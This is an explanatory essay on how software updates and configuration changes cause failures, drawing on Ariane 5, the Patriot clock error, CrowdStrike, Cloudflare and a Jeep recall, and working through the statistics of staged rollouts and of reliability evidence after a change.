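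Another possible explanation, which Lutz and Mikulski favour, is thorough testing. Lutz's 1993 study found that most critical problems during spacecraft testing involved requirements or interfaces. If so few remained after launch, the tests had presumably caught the rest. This is plausible, because tests catch incorrect requirements more easily than missing ones. But that study covered Voyager and Galileo, and only Galileo is among the seven, so the comparison is only rough. A factory interlock is also unlikely to be tested as thoroughly as a spacecraft, which could leave more incorrect requirements for an operator to discover.

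HSE mostly heard about injuries and near misses, while spacecraft operators also reported problems that the on-board protection had already dealt with. Two of the seven spacecraft supplied 120 of the 199 reports in the larger set, so the pattern may largely reflect those two missions.

A more serious problem is that counting reports gives a near miss the same weight as the loss of a spacecraft. Mars Polar Lander sent no data during its descent, so its operators had no odd behaviour to report before it was lost. An incomplete software specification probably contributed to that loss. Specification errors could therefore be rare among the reports and still contribute to one of the worst outcomes.

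The study is reasonable evidence that when a well-tested system has requirements problems in service, the cause is usually a gap in the written requirements rather than a mistake in them. It is weak evidence against HSE's broader claim. The gaps were also hard to foresee, and Lutz and Mikulski could not easily see how better work before launch would have prevented the later changes.

### Ariane 5 and the reuse of working software

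The European rocket Ariane 5 broke up about 40 seconds into its first flight, on 4 June 1996. According to the Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996), the failure began in software that had worked on an earlier rocket, Ariane 4, but served no purpose on Ariane 5.

The software ran in two inertial reference units, which measured the rocket's orientation and movement. One was active and the other was a backup with identical hardware and software. Part of the program aligned the units before lift-off. On Ariane 4, this part kept running for 50 seconds after the units entered flight mode, so that the launch crew could resume a countdown stopped in its last few seconds without waiting 45 minutes or more for a new alignment. They used this feature once, in 1989. Ariane 5 had a different countdown and didn't need the feature, but the engineers kept it so that the two rockets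 would have the same software. On Ariane 5, it ran for roughly the first 40 seconds of flight.

A program on the Ariane 5 rocket calculated a value related to horizontal velocity and converted it from a 64-bit number to a 16-bit one, which can't exceed 32,767. Ariane 5 built up horizontal velocity five times as fast as Ariane 4, so about 30 seconds after lift-off the value was too large for the 16-bit number and the conversion failed.

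The specification required a unit to shut down its processor after any such error. This made sense for a random hardware failure, because the backup would take over. But the backup had shut down about 0.05 seconds earlier for the same reason. The active unit then sent diagnostic data, which the main computer treated as flight data. The computer swivelled the engine nozzles to correct a deviation that had not happened. The rocket turned more than 20 degrees away from its direction of travel, and the air tore it apart.

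The engineers who left the conversion unprotected seem to have been right that the value would stay within its limit on Ariane 4. As a rough check, suppose the value grew steadily from lift-off and reached its limit after 30 seconds on Ariane 5. On Ariane 4, growing at a fifth of that rate, it would have reached (40/30)/5, or 27%, of the limit when the routine stopped after 40 seconds. The engineers had found seven variables that might cause this kind of error. They protected only four because they wanted to keep the computer's workload below 80% and believed that the other three either had a physical limit or a large margin. They did not record this reasoning in the code.

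Nobody repeated the analysis for Ariane 5. The project's partners agreed to leave the rocket's trajectory out of the units' specification, so the supplier was not required to test them against it. The project had also planned to include the real units in simulations of the whole flight, but dropped the plan in 1992, partly because it considered the units already qualified. The Inquiry Board concluded that a test with Ariane 5's trajectory would have revealed the problem.

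The Board attributed the loss to "specification and design errors", and both descriptions fit. The specification omitted the trajectory, and the design allowed one oversized number to shut down a working computer. But neither error caused harm on Ariane 4. The decisive event was the reuse of the software, which has no obvious place in a classification by phase.

The Board thought the engineers had probably kept the unneeded function because they considered it unwise to change software that worked well. The evidence on faulty corrections supports that caution, but only while the software keeps doing the same job.

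### The Patriot clock at Dhahran

On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, an American Patriot missile battery at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, failed to track an incoming Scud missile, which hit a barracks and killed 28 soldiers. The Patriot's designers had expected it to defend Europe against aircraft and to move every few hours to avoid detection. In the Gulf, the Army mostly used it at fixed sites against missiles flying more than twice as fast as those aircraft. GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992) found that the Dhahran battery had been running for over 100 hours, with a timing error that grew every hour.

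The system counted time in tenths of a second from when it was switched on. To get seconds, the program multiplied the count by 0.1. A computer that works in binary can't store 0.1 exactly, just as nobody can write a third exactly in decimals. Skeel, in *Roundoff Error and the Patriot Missile*, worked out that the stored value was too small by one part in 2²⁰, or about one in a million. The error in the converted time was therefore:

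running time in seconds ÷ 1,048,576

After 100 hours, or 360,000 seconds, the error comes to 0.3433 seconds. The Patriot used the time to predict where a missile would appear next, and processed radar signals only from a region around that point, called the range gate. Israeli data showed that the gate had shifted by 20% after eight hours, and Army officials said that the system would lose track of a Scud once the shift reached 50%. The last column below extrapolates from the Israeli measurement, assuming that the shift grows in proportion to time.

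| Hours running | Clock error in seconds | Shift of the range gate | Shift as a share of the gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 m | 2.5% |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 m | 20% |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 m | 50% |
| 48 | 0.1648 | 330 m | 120% |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 m | 250% |

(GAO's distances imply a speed of about 2,000 metres per second. At the 3,750 miles per hour that it gives elsewhere for a Scud, the shift after 100 hours would be about 575 metres, which is still far too much.)

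This explanation is incomplete, because the program predicts a missile's position using the time between two radar pulses, and how long the system has been on shouldn't matter. The software engineer Martyn Thomas raised this objection, which Ladkin (2015) discusses in *Causal Analysis of the 1991 Patriot Missile System Failure*. If both pulse times are slow by 0.3433 seconds, subtracting one from the other removes almost all of the error. For pulses one second apart, the remaining error is about a millionth of a second, in which a Scud travels roughly two millimetres.

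According to Skeel, an edit had stopped the errors from cancelling. While adapting the Patriot to fast missiles, programmers had added a more accurate way of converting the time, but they did not use it in all of the half a dozen or so places where it was necessary. The program then subtracted a less accurate time from a more accurate one, which left the whole 0.3433-second error in the result.

Skeel doesn't name his source, and GAO's report doesn't mention the incomplete edit, though it says the Army modified the software six times during the conflict. His account is still the more convincing one because it explains why the running time mattered. If he is right, the Patriot is only partly an example of unchanged software. The inexact 0.1 was about 20 years old and nearly harmless until the edit made its error matter and continuous running made that error large.

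The role of the specification is also uncertain. Ladkin points out that GAO doesn't say whether the requirements limited how long the system could run. If they did, the Army was using the system outside its specification; if not, the specification may have been incomplete. Skeel also notes serious doubts about whether Patriots could hit Scuds at all, so a correct clock might not have saved the barracks.

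Faults like this one are an exception to the rule that software does not get worse with time. Grottke, Nikora and Trivedi (2010), in *An empirical investigation of fault types in space mission system software*, call them ageing-related bugs, which can make a program fail more often the longer it runs. A restart often helps because it clears whatever has built up. Turning the Patriot off and on took 60 to 90 seconds and reset its clock to zero.

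### Monitoring assumptions in service

The Army learned of the Patriot's error two weeks before the attack. Israeli crews had recorded data from their systems, and their figures for the shift after eight hours of running reached the Patriot project office on 11 February. Officials confirmed the problem and released corrected software on 16 February. GAO found that they had not used the data to calculate the 20-hour limit on safe running. They assumed that other crews did not run their systems for eight hours or more at a time. On 21 February they warned users about "very long run times" without saying how long that meant. The corrected software reached Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the attack.

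A steadily growing error with a known limit is the easiest kind to monitor. The tank controller, for instance, could measure how long the water keeps rising after each close command. With a new valve the water rises for 20 seconds, and the tank overflows if the time exceeds 25, so an alarm at 22 would give staff a chance to service a slowing valve. Counters and dates are even more predictable, because engineers can calculate when each one will run out if they know it exists.

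Monitoring gives much less protection against a sudden change. Data from Ariane 4 would have shown a comfortable margin on every flight, but the first Ariane 5 flight exceeded the limit within 30 seconds. Engineers needed to compare the old assumption with the new trajectory before launch. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board recommended identifying every implicit assumption in the flight software about the values it would receive from the equipment, and checking each one against the limits on that equipment's use.

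Detecting a violated assumption also doesn't help unless the software responds safely. Ariane 5's software detected the oversized number immediately, then shut down the unit the rocket needed to steer. The Board wanted such units to keep sending their best estimate instead.

Rare events are the hardest to monitor for, because a monitor can check only the assumptions someone has thought of. Lutz and Mikulski left open how many of the events in their study engineers could have anticipated through monitoring. Growing noise in a sensor might give some warning, but a cloud of debris probably would not. Near misses can reveal assumptions that nobody had listed. In six of the reports Lutz and Mikulski studied, the spacecraft's own protection had responded to the problem, and engineers used what they learned to write a new requirement.

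Monitoring can create its own risks. American commanders in the Gulf had portable recorders like the Israeli ones but chose not to use them because they feared the recorders might shut the Patriots down. When monitoring reveals a problem, a rule such as "restart every eight hours" can be introduced quickly, but it depends on people following it every time, and on a long mission the staff who understand the reason for it will eventually leave. Lutz and Mikulski therefore recommend changing the software rather than the procedure when a mistake would have severe consequences, even though the change could introduce a fault.

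## How updates spread failures across many systems

In 1991 the Patriot's corrected software took ten days to reach Dhahran. Cloud companies can now change settings worldwide in seconds, so one mistake can cause failures on every system that receives the change before anyone notices the first failure.

### From a build to a fleet

An update begins as an edit to source code. Tools turn the code into a build, a version that is ready to run, and automated tests check it. The build then has to reach the fleet, which is all the systems that run the software. *Making Deployments Safe at Meta* (KL, Korenkov and colleagues, 2026) describes how Facebook's parent company does this for thousands of services.

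Meta first runs new builds of complex services on test machines that receive copies of real traffic. Each build then goes through a staged rollout, starting with a few production machines or one small region and moving to larger groups only if the first ones work well. At each stage, Meta waits for a set period, called the bake time, and compares the updated machines with similar ones still running the old version. Heavy traffic slows both groups, so it isn't mistaken for a problem with the update. If the updated machines do worse, most of Meta's deployment systems automatically return them to the previous version, while others pause the rollout and call an engineer.

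Such a comparison reveals crashes quickly, but some faults emerge only after hours of traffic, and a longer comparison delays the other updates in the queue. False alarms are also a problem, because engineers stop investigating when a check keeps blocking good updates. KL and colleagues report that Meta reduced its false positive rate from 12.1% to 2.7% in a year. They also point out that a check too loose to ever raise an alarm would catch nothing, so the lower rate is an improvement only if the checks still stop bad updates.

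### Why identical copies fail together

Cloud services run many copies of a program so that the others can take over when one fails. But like two computers with the dryer's 20-second timer, the copies share any fault in the program. Suppose three servers are each down 1% of the time for unrelated reasons. All three will be down together for about 32 seconds a year. If the company also installs 1,000 updates a year on all three at once, and one update crashes every server for an hour, that hour is more than 100 times as long as the 32 seconds from unrelated failures. Adding a fourth server would not help, because it would get the same update.

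*Why Does the Cloud Stop Computing?* (Gunawi, Hao and colleagues, 2016) describes several cases in which the same problem affected more than one machine. In one, the primary and backup network devices had the same memory fault. In another, expiring certificates caused connection errors on multiple storage servers.

Using different equipment can limit how far a failure spreads. *Lessons Learned from Twenty Years of Site Reliability Engineering*, by Walcer, Guliani and colleagues, describes a regional outage at Google in March 2020, when a change in traffic exposed a fault in a network device. Google used the same model and version of the device across its network, but it also had several separate backbones, so important traffic could still travel over one that worked.

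Automatic updates can make machines fail together even if their owner releases no changes. Datadog's *2023-03-08 Incident* (2023) explains how an operating-system update disrupted the monitoring company's servers. All of them installed updates between 06:00 and 07:00 UTC each day, and more than 90% ran the affected version of the operating system. Some servers were unaffected because they had not yet downloaded the update when that day's installation began.

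### Why configuration data gets weaker checks

Configuration data, the settings, tables and rules that software reads and people can change without changing its code, can be as dangerous as code. If the tank controller's closing level were a setting, an operator could raise it from 90% to 95%, and the water would reach 103%.

Configuration changes get weaker checks partly because people value being able to make them quickly. Cloudflare, which carries and protects traffic for many websites, describes an example in *Code Orange* (2025). It released new software first to its own employees, then to growing percentages of customers, with automatic rollback if something went wrong. But a configuration change skipped these stages and reached 90% of its servers within seconds. This let the company respond quickly to attackers, but after two outages it concluded that such speed was "rarely necessary".

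Another reason may be that configuration data looks like an input to a finished product, so people feel they have already tested the product. But a new setting can make a program run instructions it has never run before, or run old ones with values nobody has tried.

### Google's triggers and root causes

Google's engineers report what went wrong in postmortems, using a standard template that records the trigger and the root cause separately. Google's *Results of Postmortem Analysis* summarises a sample of thousands of these reports from 2010 to 2017.

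| Trigger | Share of outages |
|---|---|
| Program release | 37% |
| Configuration release | 31% |
| Change in user behaviour | 9% |
| Processing pipeline | 6% |
| Change by a service provider | 5% |
| Declining performance | 5% |
| Capacity management | 5% |
| Hardware | 2% |

| Root cause | Share of outages |
|---|---|
| Software | 41.35% |
| Failure in the development process | 20.23% |
| Complex system behaviour | 16.90% |
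| Deployment planning | 6.74% |
| Network failure | 2.75% |

Releases of programs and configuration data triggered 68% of the outages. This is a good reason to watch systems closely during a release and limit how many receive it at once. But a release can activate an old fault, so the faults behind these outages weren't necessarily in the new releases. For example, a new setting might turn on a feature that has been faulty for three years. Google would presumably record the configuration release as the trigger and software as the root cause.

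Google does not show how its trigger and root-cause categories overlap, so the proportion of release-triggered outages that began with an old fault is unknown. The root-cause categories don't correspond to life-cycle phases, since a missing requirement could count as software, a failure in the development process or complex system behaviour.

In a fleet as large as Google's, parts must break all the time, but spare machines usually take over before users notice. The low figure for hardware therefore doesn't mean that hardware rarely fails.

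Google calls these the top eight triggers, but their percentages add up to 100, so they may be shares of the outages in those eight categories rather than of all outages. As with the FDA's 79%, calculating the risk of a single release would also require the number of releases.

### Outages counted from public reports

Gunawi and colleagues studied 32 popular internet services using news stories and companies' postmortems. They found 597 unplanned outages from 2009 to 2015, but the reports gave a cause for only 242. Their table lists upgrades at 16%, network problems at 15%, bugs at 15% and configuration at 10%.

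Those percentages are shares of the 340 causes recorded, and an outage can have several causes, so they are lower than the corresponding shares of outages. Upgrades contributed to 54 of the 242 explained outages (22%), and configuration problems to 34 (14%). Seven outages involved both, so 81 (33%) involved at least one.

That is still about half of Google's 68%. The difference could come from what the two studies counted. Google recorded the event that started an outage, while Gunawi and colleagues recorded whatever causes a public report mentioned. If a company blamed "a software error" without saying that it had released the software an hour earlier, they would count the outage as a bug. The public sample also favours popular services and outages large enough to make the news.

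*Incidents* (2019), a practitioner's analysis of several hundred incidents, found that changes triggered about a third of the harm to customers. More than 40% of the incidents ended on their own before anyone had explained them. An earlier analysis of just over 100 critical incidents attributed more than two-thirds of them to changes, but its test was whether a change had come before the incident. A company that makes a few thousand changes every working day will have made one before almost any incident, whether or not the change triggered it.

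More recent collections have not resolved this. For *When changes break things*, a student project at Delft University of Technology, Bunschoten (2025) collected 979 public incident reports from Google, only 258 of which gave a root cause. Incidents involving software versions took an average of 69.8 hours to repair, compared with 26.7 hours overall, but they were the least common type. Repair times for code defects had a mean of 54 hours and a standard deviation of 164, so a few very long incidents could account for much of the average.

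*An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (2025) found that engineers used rollback to deal with 15.2% of incidents, reversing program updates in 8.9% and configuration changes in 6.3%. Changes probably caused those incidents. They may have caused others too, since engineers can correct a bad setting without restoring the old one, so 15.2% is more useful as a rough minimum than as an estimate of the share caused by changes.

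The largest of the new collections, *CloudIR-Bench* (2026), contains 950 public reports from five cloud systems and includes 911 root causes. Atlassian supplied 429 of the reports, or 45%, so its reporting habits could strongly affect any overall percentage. The failure categories also mix causes with effects. Configuration errors and cascading failures are listed as separate categories, although a configuration error can cause a cascading failure. Shares based on these categories would be hard to compare with Google's triggers.

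*Cloud Uptime Archive* (2025) notes that cloud services, unlike cars, have no standard reliability evaluation. Until one exists, Google's figures remain valuable because its engineers had internal records and separated triggers from root causes. However, the figures cover only one company, up to 2017.

### CrowdStrike, July 2024

CrowdStrike makes a security program that looks for signs of attack on customers' computers. On 19 July 2024 the company distributed a configuration file that sent more than 8 million Windows systems into reboot loops, according to TechTarget's *CrowdStrike details errors that led to mass IT outage*. The failure grounded airlines and disrupted hospitals on several continents.

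CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the fault to a sensor version released in February. CrowdStrike's engineers send new detection rules to sensors in configuration files so they don't have to release a new sensor for each new kind of attack. They write each rule by filling in the fields of a template. The February version added a template for detecting attacks that abuse the channels Windows programs use to communicate. The template's definition listed 21 fields, but the sensor's code supplied only 20 values to compare with them.

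The mismatch was harmless at first because every rule had a wildcard in field 21. A wildcard matches anything, so the sensor didn't need to look up the missing value. On 19 July, CrowdStrike sent out two more rules, one of which required a particular match in field 21. The next time Windows reported the relevant kind of activity, the sensor tried to read a 21st value from a list of 20, which crashed the whole computer. Part of the sensor starts early in the Windows boot process, which helps explain why restarting the computer crashed it again.

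Several checks could have caught the fault:

| Check | Why it missed the fault |
|---|---|
| Automated tests of the template | All 12 test cases used a wildcard in field 21 |
| Stress test | It used a rule designed to match any value |
| Validation of the new file | The validator assumed that the sensor would supply 21 values |
| Microsoft's certification tests | They covered each sensor with the configuration files current at the time, not later ones |
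| Staged rollout | CrowdStrike did not use one for these files |

The file passed validation because the validator compared it with the template's definition, which was itself faulty. A system tested against a faulty specification can pass in the same way. Running the new rule in a real sensor would have tested the definition as well. CrowdStrike ran such a test when it introduced the template but did not repeat it for each new rule.

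The company fairly attributes the crash to a "confluence" of problems, but a test using one rule without a wildcard in field 21 would have exposed them. That trigger is as simple as most of those Wallace and Kuhn identified in medical devices.

The failure also shows how much a count of failures by cause depends on the categories used. A configuration release triggered it, but the fault was in the sensor's code and template definition, both of which CrowdStrike had introduced in an update to an existing product. The company stressed that the July file was configuration data and "not code or a kernel driver". That is accurate, but it did not prevent the failure, because a kernel driver (a program that runs in the core of the operating system) read the file.

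CrowdStrike has since added a check that stops the sensor from reading past the end of the list, and it now releases these files in stages. The check would have prevented this crash on every machine. Releasing the files in stages would have limited the damage, and it also protects against faults that nobody has thought of.

### Cloudflare, November 2025

Cloudflare's outage on 18 November 2025 also began with a configuration file, but a program had generated this one. The file listed the features that a machine-learning model used to decide whether a website visitor was a person or a bot. Cloudflare (2025) explained the failure in a post the same day.

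A database query rebuilt the file every five minutes. At 11:05 UTC, engineers began changing permissions in the database so that users could see details of some underlying tables. The query had been written on the assumption that those details would stay hidden. It now returned duplicate rows, and the file exceeded the 200 features for which the traffic software had reserved memory. The software treated this as a fatal error and stopped serving any traffic that depended on the bot check. (Cloudflare says that the file doubled in size and that the model used about 60 features. Twice 60 is only 120, so the file must have grown by more than that or started with more rows.)

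Engineers were introducing the database change gradually, but its effects spread worldwide because each new file went to the entire network, whether or not the query had run on an updated part of the database. The network failed, recovered and failed again as bad and good files alternated, which made the engineers suspect an attack. They stopped distributing new files at 14:24 and restored most traffic by 14:30 with an earlier version of the file.

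As with Ariane 5, the software detected a value outside its limits and stopped something essential. Cloudflare later wrote that it could have used safe default values and let the traffic through with less accurate bot detection. A second configuration change caused another outage on 5 December, before the company had introduced staged rollouts for configuration. Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2026) announced on 1 May that this work was complete.

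### Jeep, October 2025

On 10 October 2025, owners of Jeep Wrangler 4xe plug-in hybrids received a wireless update meant for the telematics system, which handles the vehicle's communications. The update also affected the engine and motor. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25V710* (2025), which the manufacturer filed with the US road-safety regulator, incomplete communication with the telematics unit could restart the hybrid control processor, which WardsAuto describes as the vehicle's central computer. If that happened on the road, the vehicle could lose power without warning.

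By 14 October the regulator had received more than 200 complaints. The manufacturer opened an investigation that day and filed a recall of 24,238 vehicles on 17 October. As of 15 October it knew of no accidents or injuries. It also had 235 reports that might concern the fault. Even if every complaint and report came from a different owner, together they covered less than 2% of the vehicles. The proportion that lost power could be higher, because some owners may not have reported it.

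*Jeep Issues Emergency Recall for OTA-Bricked Wrangler 4xes* (Hurd, 2025) reports that rolling back the update solved the problem, but too late for owners who had already had their vehicles towed. The recall report describes the temporary remedy as a change to "backend policy", apparently made on the company's own servers. Jeep was lucky that it could use the same wireless connection that had spread the fault to limit it within days, without waiting for every owner to visit a dealer.

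### How many trial systems are enough?

Suppose a fault in an update will strike a fraction q of all systems during the trial period. The chance that any one system escapes is 1 − q. If the systems are independent, the chance that all n trial systems escape is (1 − q)ⁿ, so the chance of seeing at least one failure is:

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

If a fault affects one system in 1,000, a trial on 1,000 systems has a 63% chance of revealing it, and a trial on 3,000 has a 95% chance.

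| Systems that fail | 100 in the trial | 1,000 in the trial | 3,000 in the trial | 30,000 in the trial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 63% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10% | 63% | 95% | over 99.9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 10% | 26% | 95% |

If a fault affects a small fraction q of systems, a trial needs about 3/q systems to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. If the Jeep fault had struck one vehicle in 100, for example, a trial of about 300 would have been enough. The CrowdStrike file probably crashed nearly every Windows machine that received it while running the affected sensor, so a trial on a handful of those machines would have been enough.

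Releasing an update with q = 1/1,000 to a million systems at once would cause about 1,000 failures. A trial on 3,000 of those systems would cause three on average. If any failure stops the rollout, the other 997,000 systems receive the update only in the 5% of cases in which no trial system fails. The expected total is about 3 + 0.05 × 997, or 53 failures.

This assumes that someone can recognise a failure caused by the update. Suppose one system in 1,000 would normally crash during the trial period, and a faulty update doubles that rate. A trial on 1,000 systems would average one crash with a good update and two with the faulty one. Stopping the rollout after two crashes would catch the faulty update only 59% of the time and would wrongly stop a good one 26% of the time. With 10,000 systems and a limit of 15 crashes, those figures improve to 90% and 8%. Meta lets engineers skip some checks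 on its smallest trial groups because it is hard to tell faulty updates from good ones in small groups.

### When trial systems are not independent

The formula overstates the value of a trial if the trial systems resemble one another. Suppose one customer in 1,000 uses a setting that triggers the fault, and each customer uses the same setting on all its machines. If 1,000 trial machines belong to only ten customers, the trial has a 1% chance of revealing the fault, because it covers ten independent cases rather than 1,000. A trial limited to a company's employees cannot reveal the fault if none of them uses the setting.

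A trial on many systems can miss a fault that depends on time, because time can affect all of them in the same way. A fault that appears only on 29 February will not appear in any trial in June. A fault that needs 100 hours of continuous running, like the Patriot's clock error, will not appear in a trial of 1,000 machines that run for an hour each, even though they run for 1,000 hours in total.

Some faults also stay hidden until a later change triggers them. A staged rollout of CrowdStrike's February sensor could not have revealed the mismatch, because every rule at that time had a wildcard in field 21. Only a trial of the July file could have revealed it, which is a strong reason to stage configuration changes as well as program releases.

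A staged rollout can itself cause failures, because it makes old and new versions work side by side. *What bugs cause production cloud incidents?* (2019), a summary of research by Liu and colleagues, reports that changes in data format accounted for 21% of the software bugs behind severe incidents. For example, one component might start storing dates in a new form while another still expects the old one. Such a fault could disappear once every component is updated, so a team needs to test the old and new versions together as well as the fully updated system.

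### When rollback is impossible

Rollback works best when the faulty system can still receive instructions and the update changed only the program. A computer that crashes every time it starts may be unable to download a correction. CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024) reported that the number of Windows sensors online was more than 97% of its earlier level on 24 July, five days after the update, and about 99% on 29 July. These percentages include sensors on machines that never crashed, so they overstate how quickly the affected machines recovered.

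Sometimes the failure also disables the tools needed for the rollback. During Cloudflare's outages, security systems kept some of its engineers from using tools they needed. Customers had trouble logging in to Cloudflare's control panel because the login page depended on a service that had failed. Some equipment, including some of the A320 computers, can't receive the old software remotely.

Rolling back to the old version of a program doesn't restore data that the new version has changed. If an update converts customer records to a new format, the old version may be unable to read them. *Understanding and Detecting Software Upgrade Failures in Distributed Systems* found that failures during upgrades can have lasting effects that a simple rollback does not repair. A team can reduce this risk by first releasing a version that reads both formats, then writing the new format only after every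 system can read it.

Rollback also can't undo effects outside the software, such as a drug dose that a pump has already delivered or a crash that has already happened. For systems that can cause such harm, even three failures in a trial could be too many, and a dangerous change should not be tested first on equipment that someone depends on.

### Are small, frequent releases safer?

Walcer and colleagues argue that frequent releases make each one less likely to go wrong, provided the team tests them properly. Their example is an outage of Google's payment system in March 2022. Engineers had removed every use of a database field from the code, so they deleted the field. But one part of the system received releases slowly, and the version it was running still used the field. More frequent releases would have shortened the time during which the running code differed from the code the engineers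 were looking at.

Small releases also make faults easier to trace. Suppose a team makes 100 edits, each with a 1% chance of containing a fault. If the team releases them together, the release has a 63% chance of containing at least one fault. An engineer who sees a failure must search all 100 edits, and a rollback removes the good ones too. If the team releases each edit separately, the engineer has only one to examine.

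The expected number of faults is one in both cases, and the failure rate per release falls only because there are 100 times as many releases. A company could therefore report a large improvement without preventing any faults. A fairer comparison would use failures per year, or total harm to users, for the same amount of new work.

Frequent releases also have drawbacks. If the act of releasing carries a 0.1% risk of failure, perhaps because someone selects the wrong file, 100 releases add 0.1 expected failures, while one adds 0.001. Faults that take time to appear are a more serious problem. If each update needs a week's trial, a team that releases daily will have seven trials running at once and may struggle to tell which update is slowing the systems down.

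Small releases make sense for a web service whose operators can detect most failures within minutes and reverse them. They are harder to justify for a pump or a train, where a failure may do permanent harm and an update may require stopping the equipment. The team can still make small edits and test them separately without installing each one as soon as it is ready.

AI coding tools make the number of changes a bigger concern. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers at a software company whose technology chief had asked for twice as many merged pull requests per engineer. A merged pull request is a proposed code change that has been added to the main version of the program. Output had nearly doubled after ten months, while the rate at which developers undid merged changes stayed flat.

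If the share of bad changes stays flat while the number of changes doubles, the number of bad changes also about doubles. For example, if developers revert 2% of changes, reverts rise from 20 to 40 a month when monthly output rises from 1,000 to 2,000 changes. The flat rate is still encouraging, since more haste might have produced a larger share of bad changes.

The added pull requests were larger than before, and a company can put many of them into one release, so the study does not test small releases. Because He and colleagues chose an unusually favourable company, and developers decided for themselves when to start using AI, the researchers do not claim to know the exact size of AI's effect on output.

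The revert rate is also an incomplete measure of quality, because a change counts as reverted only after somebody notices a problem and undoes it. CrowdStrike's missing value would not have raised the rate during the five months when every rule had a wildcard in field 21. The measure is particularly incomplete when review is changing. In this case, each reviewer's load roughly doubled, automated review soon covered more pull requests than human review, and people increasingly approved changes without comment.

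## What a change does to the evidence that a system is safe

Much of the evidence that a system is safe comes from the time it has run without failing. An update replaces the version that produced this evidence, so someone has to decide how much of it applies to the new version.

### What failure-free operation proves

Suppose a safety function fails on a fraction p of demands, the occasions when it needs to act. If the demands are independent, the chance that it handles n in a row correctly is (1 − p)ⁿ.

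To claim that the failure probability is below p, testers need a run of successes so long that a system failing at rate p would probably have failed during it. If they accept a chance a of being misled, they need (1 − p)ⁿ = a. Taking logarithms of both sides gives:

n = ln(a) / ln(1 − p)

Confidence in the claim is 1 − a. For p = 1/1,000 and 95% confidence, n is −2.996 / −0.0010005, or about 3,000 demands.

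| Claimed failure probability | Demands for 95% confidence | Demands for 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1 in 100 | 299 | 459 |
| Below 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| Below 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 46,050 |

For small p, the number of failure-free tests needed to support a claim that the probability of failure per test is below p is about 3/p at 95% confidence and 4.6/p at 99%. If even one test fails, the testers need a longer run to support the same claim.

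If the spin dryer stops 20 times a day for 250 days a year, it makes 25,000 stops in its five years without a lock failure. That supports a claim, with 95% confidence, that the lock fails less than once in about 8,300 stops.

The formula assumes that future demands will resemble those in the record, but nearly all of the dryer's recorded demands were stops from half speed. It also assumes that demands are independent, though *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) offers a way to calculate bounds without that assumption.

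### The limits of such claims

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, worked out what a record without failures proves about a system that runs continuously. Someone with no prior opinion of the system, who has watched it run for t₀ hours without failing, should put the chance that it runs for another t hours at:

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After 1,000 hours without a failure, a system has a 50% chance of running another 1,000 hours without one, and a 9% chance of running another 10,000. To have a 50% chance of running another billion hours without a failure, it must already have run for a billion hours without one, which is about 114,000 years.

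Civil aircraft systems must have fewer than one catastrophic failure condition per billion hours, although the official figure excluded software faults. At that rate, one such system used across a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a 10% chance of failing catastrophically in 30 years.

Other evidence, such as a development method's past success, provides only limited assurance. If a method has succeeded on all n earlier projects, Littlewood and Strigini put the chance that it succeeds on the next at (n + 1)/(n + 2), again assuming no prior opinion. Eight successes out of eight give 90%, which is far too low for a system whose failure could crash an aircraft.

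They therefore suggest designing plants and vehicles that don't rely on near-perfect software. British nuclear guidance of the time, for example, did not let anyone assume that safety-critical software would fail less than once in 10,000 demands. The table shows that about 46,000 simulated demands could support a claim at that level.

A large fleet can provide much more evidence, since a million devices running continuously accumulate a billion hours of operation in six weeks. But that evidence is available only after a million users have been exposed to the risk, and an update in the seventh week puts it in doubt.

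### Why a modification puts the record in doubt

The dryer made the 25,000 safe stops with its old motor drive. After the technician fitted the new one, the lock released too early on every stop from full speed. The dryer also made about 3,400 safe stops in the next eight months, enough under the formula to claim a failure probability below 1 in 1,000, but all of them were from half speed.

Littlewood and Strigini point out that the harm from a bad correction has no upper limit. A programmer removing a fault that appears once in 1,000 years can add one that appears every day. They see no way to become confident that this has not happened except to run the new version for a long time without a failure caused by the correction.

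Frequent updates may leave too little time to gather enough evidence that a system is safe. A function with 20 demands per working day needs about 150 working days without a failure to support a claim that it fails on no more than 1 in 1,000 demands. If its owner updates it every 62 working days, each version handles only 1,240 demands, which supports a claim of about 1 in 400. The system could run for decades without failing and still not support a stronger claim, unless some evidence carries over from one version to the next.

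### Arguing that the new version is no worse

Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021) report in *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety, from Generalised Claims of Improvement & Statistical Evidence* that IEC 61508 accepts past use as evidence only for an identical system in identical conditions. They think this could reasonably be called too strict. Small changes can drastically reduce reliability but rarely do, so the old record is still relevant, though it is hard to work out how much a change weakens it as evidence.

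*On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced...* (Littlewood, Salako and colleagues, 2020) proposes a method that starts from c, the assessor's confidence that the new version's failure probability is no higher than the old one's. The method then finds the most pessimistic conclusion consistent with c and with what the assessor knows about the old version.

Suppose the old version is known to fail once in 1,000 demands, and engineers are 90% confident that the new one is no worse. At worst, the new version is exactly as good as the old one if they are right and fails every time if they are wrong. The expected failure probability is then:

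0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.1009

So 10% doubt about the change raises the failure probability from 0.1% to about 10%. This is extremely pessimistic, but passing a few tests lowers the figure considerably, because a version that fails every time would fail the first test. The next table gives the worst-case expected failure probability when the assessor is 99% sure that the old version failed no more than once in 1,000 demands.

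| Confidence that the new version is no worse | No tests | 10 tests passed | 1,000 tests passed | 10,000 tests passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 11.1% | 0.51% | 0.104% | 0.1% |
| 99% | 2.1% | 0.17% | 0.101% | 0.1% |
| 100% | 1.1% | 0.135% | 0.1% | 0.1% |

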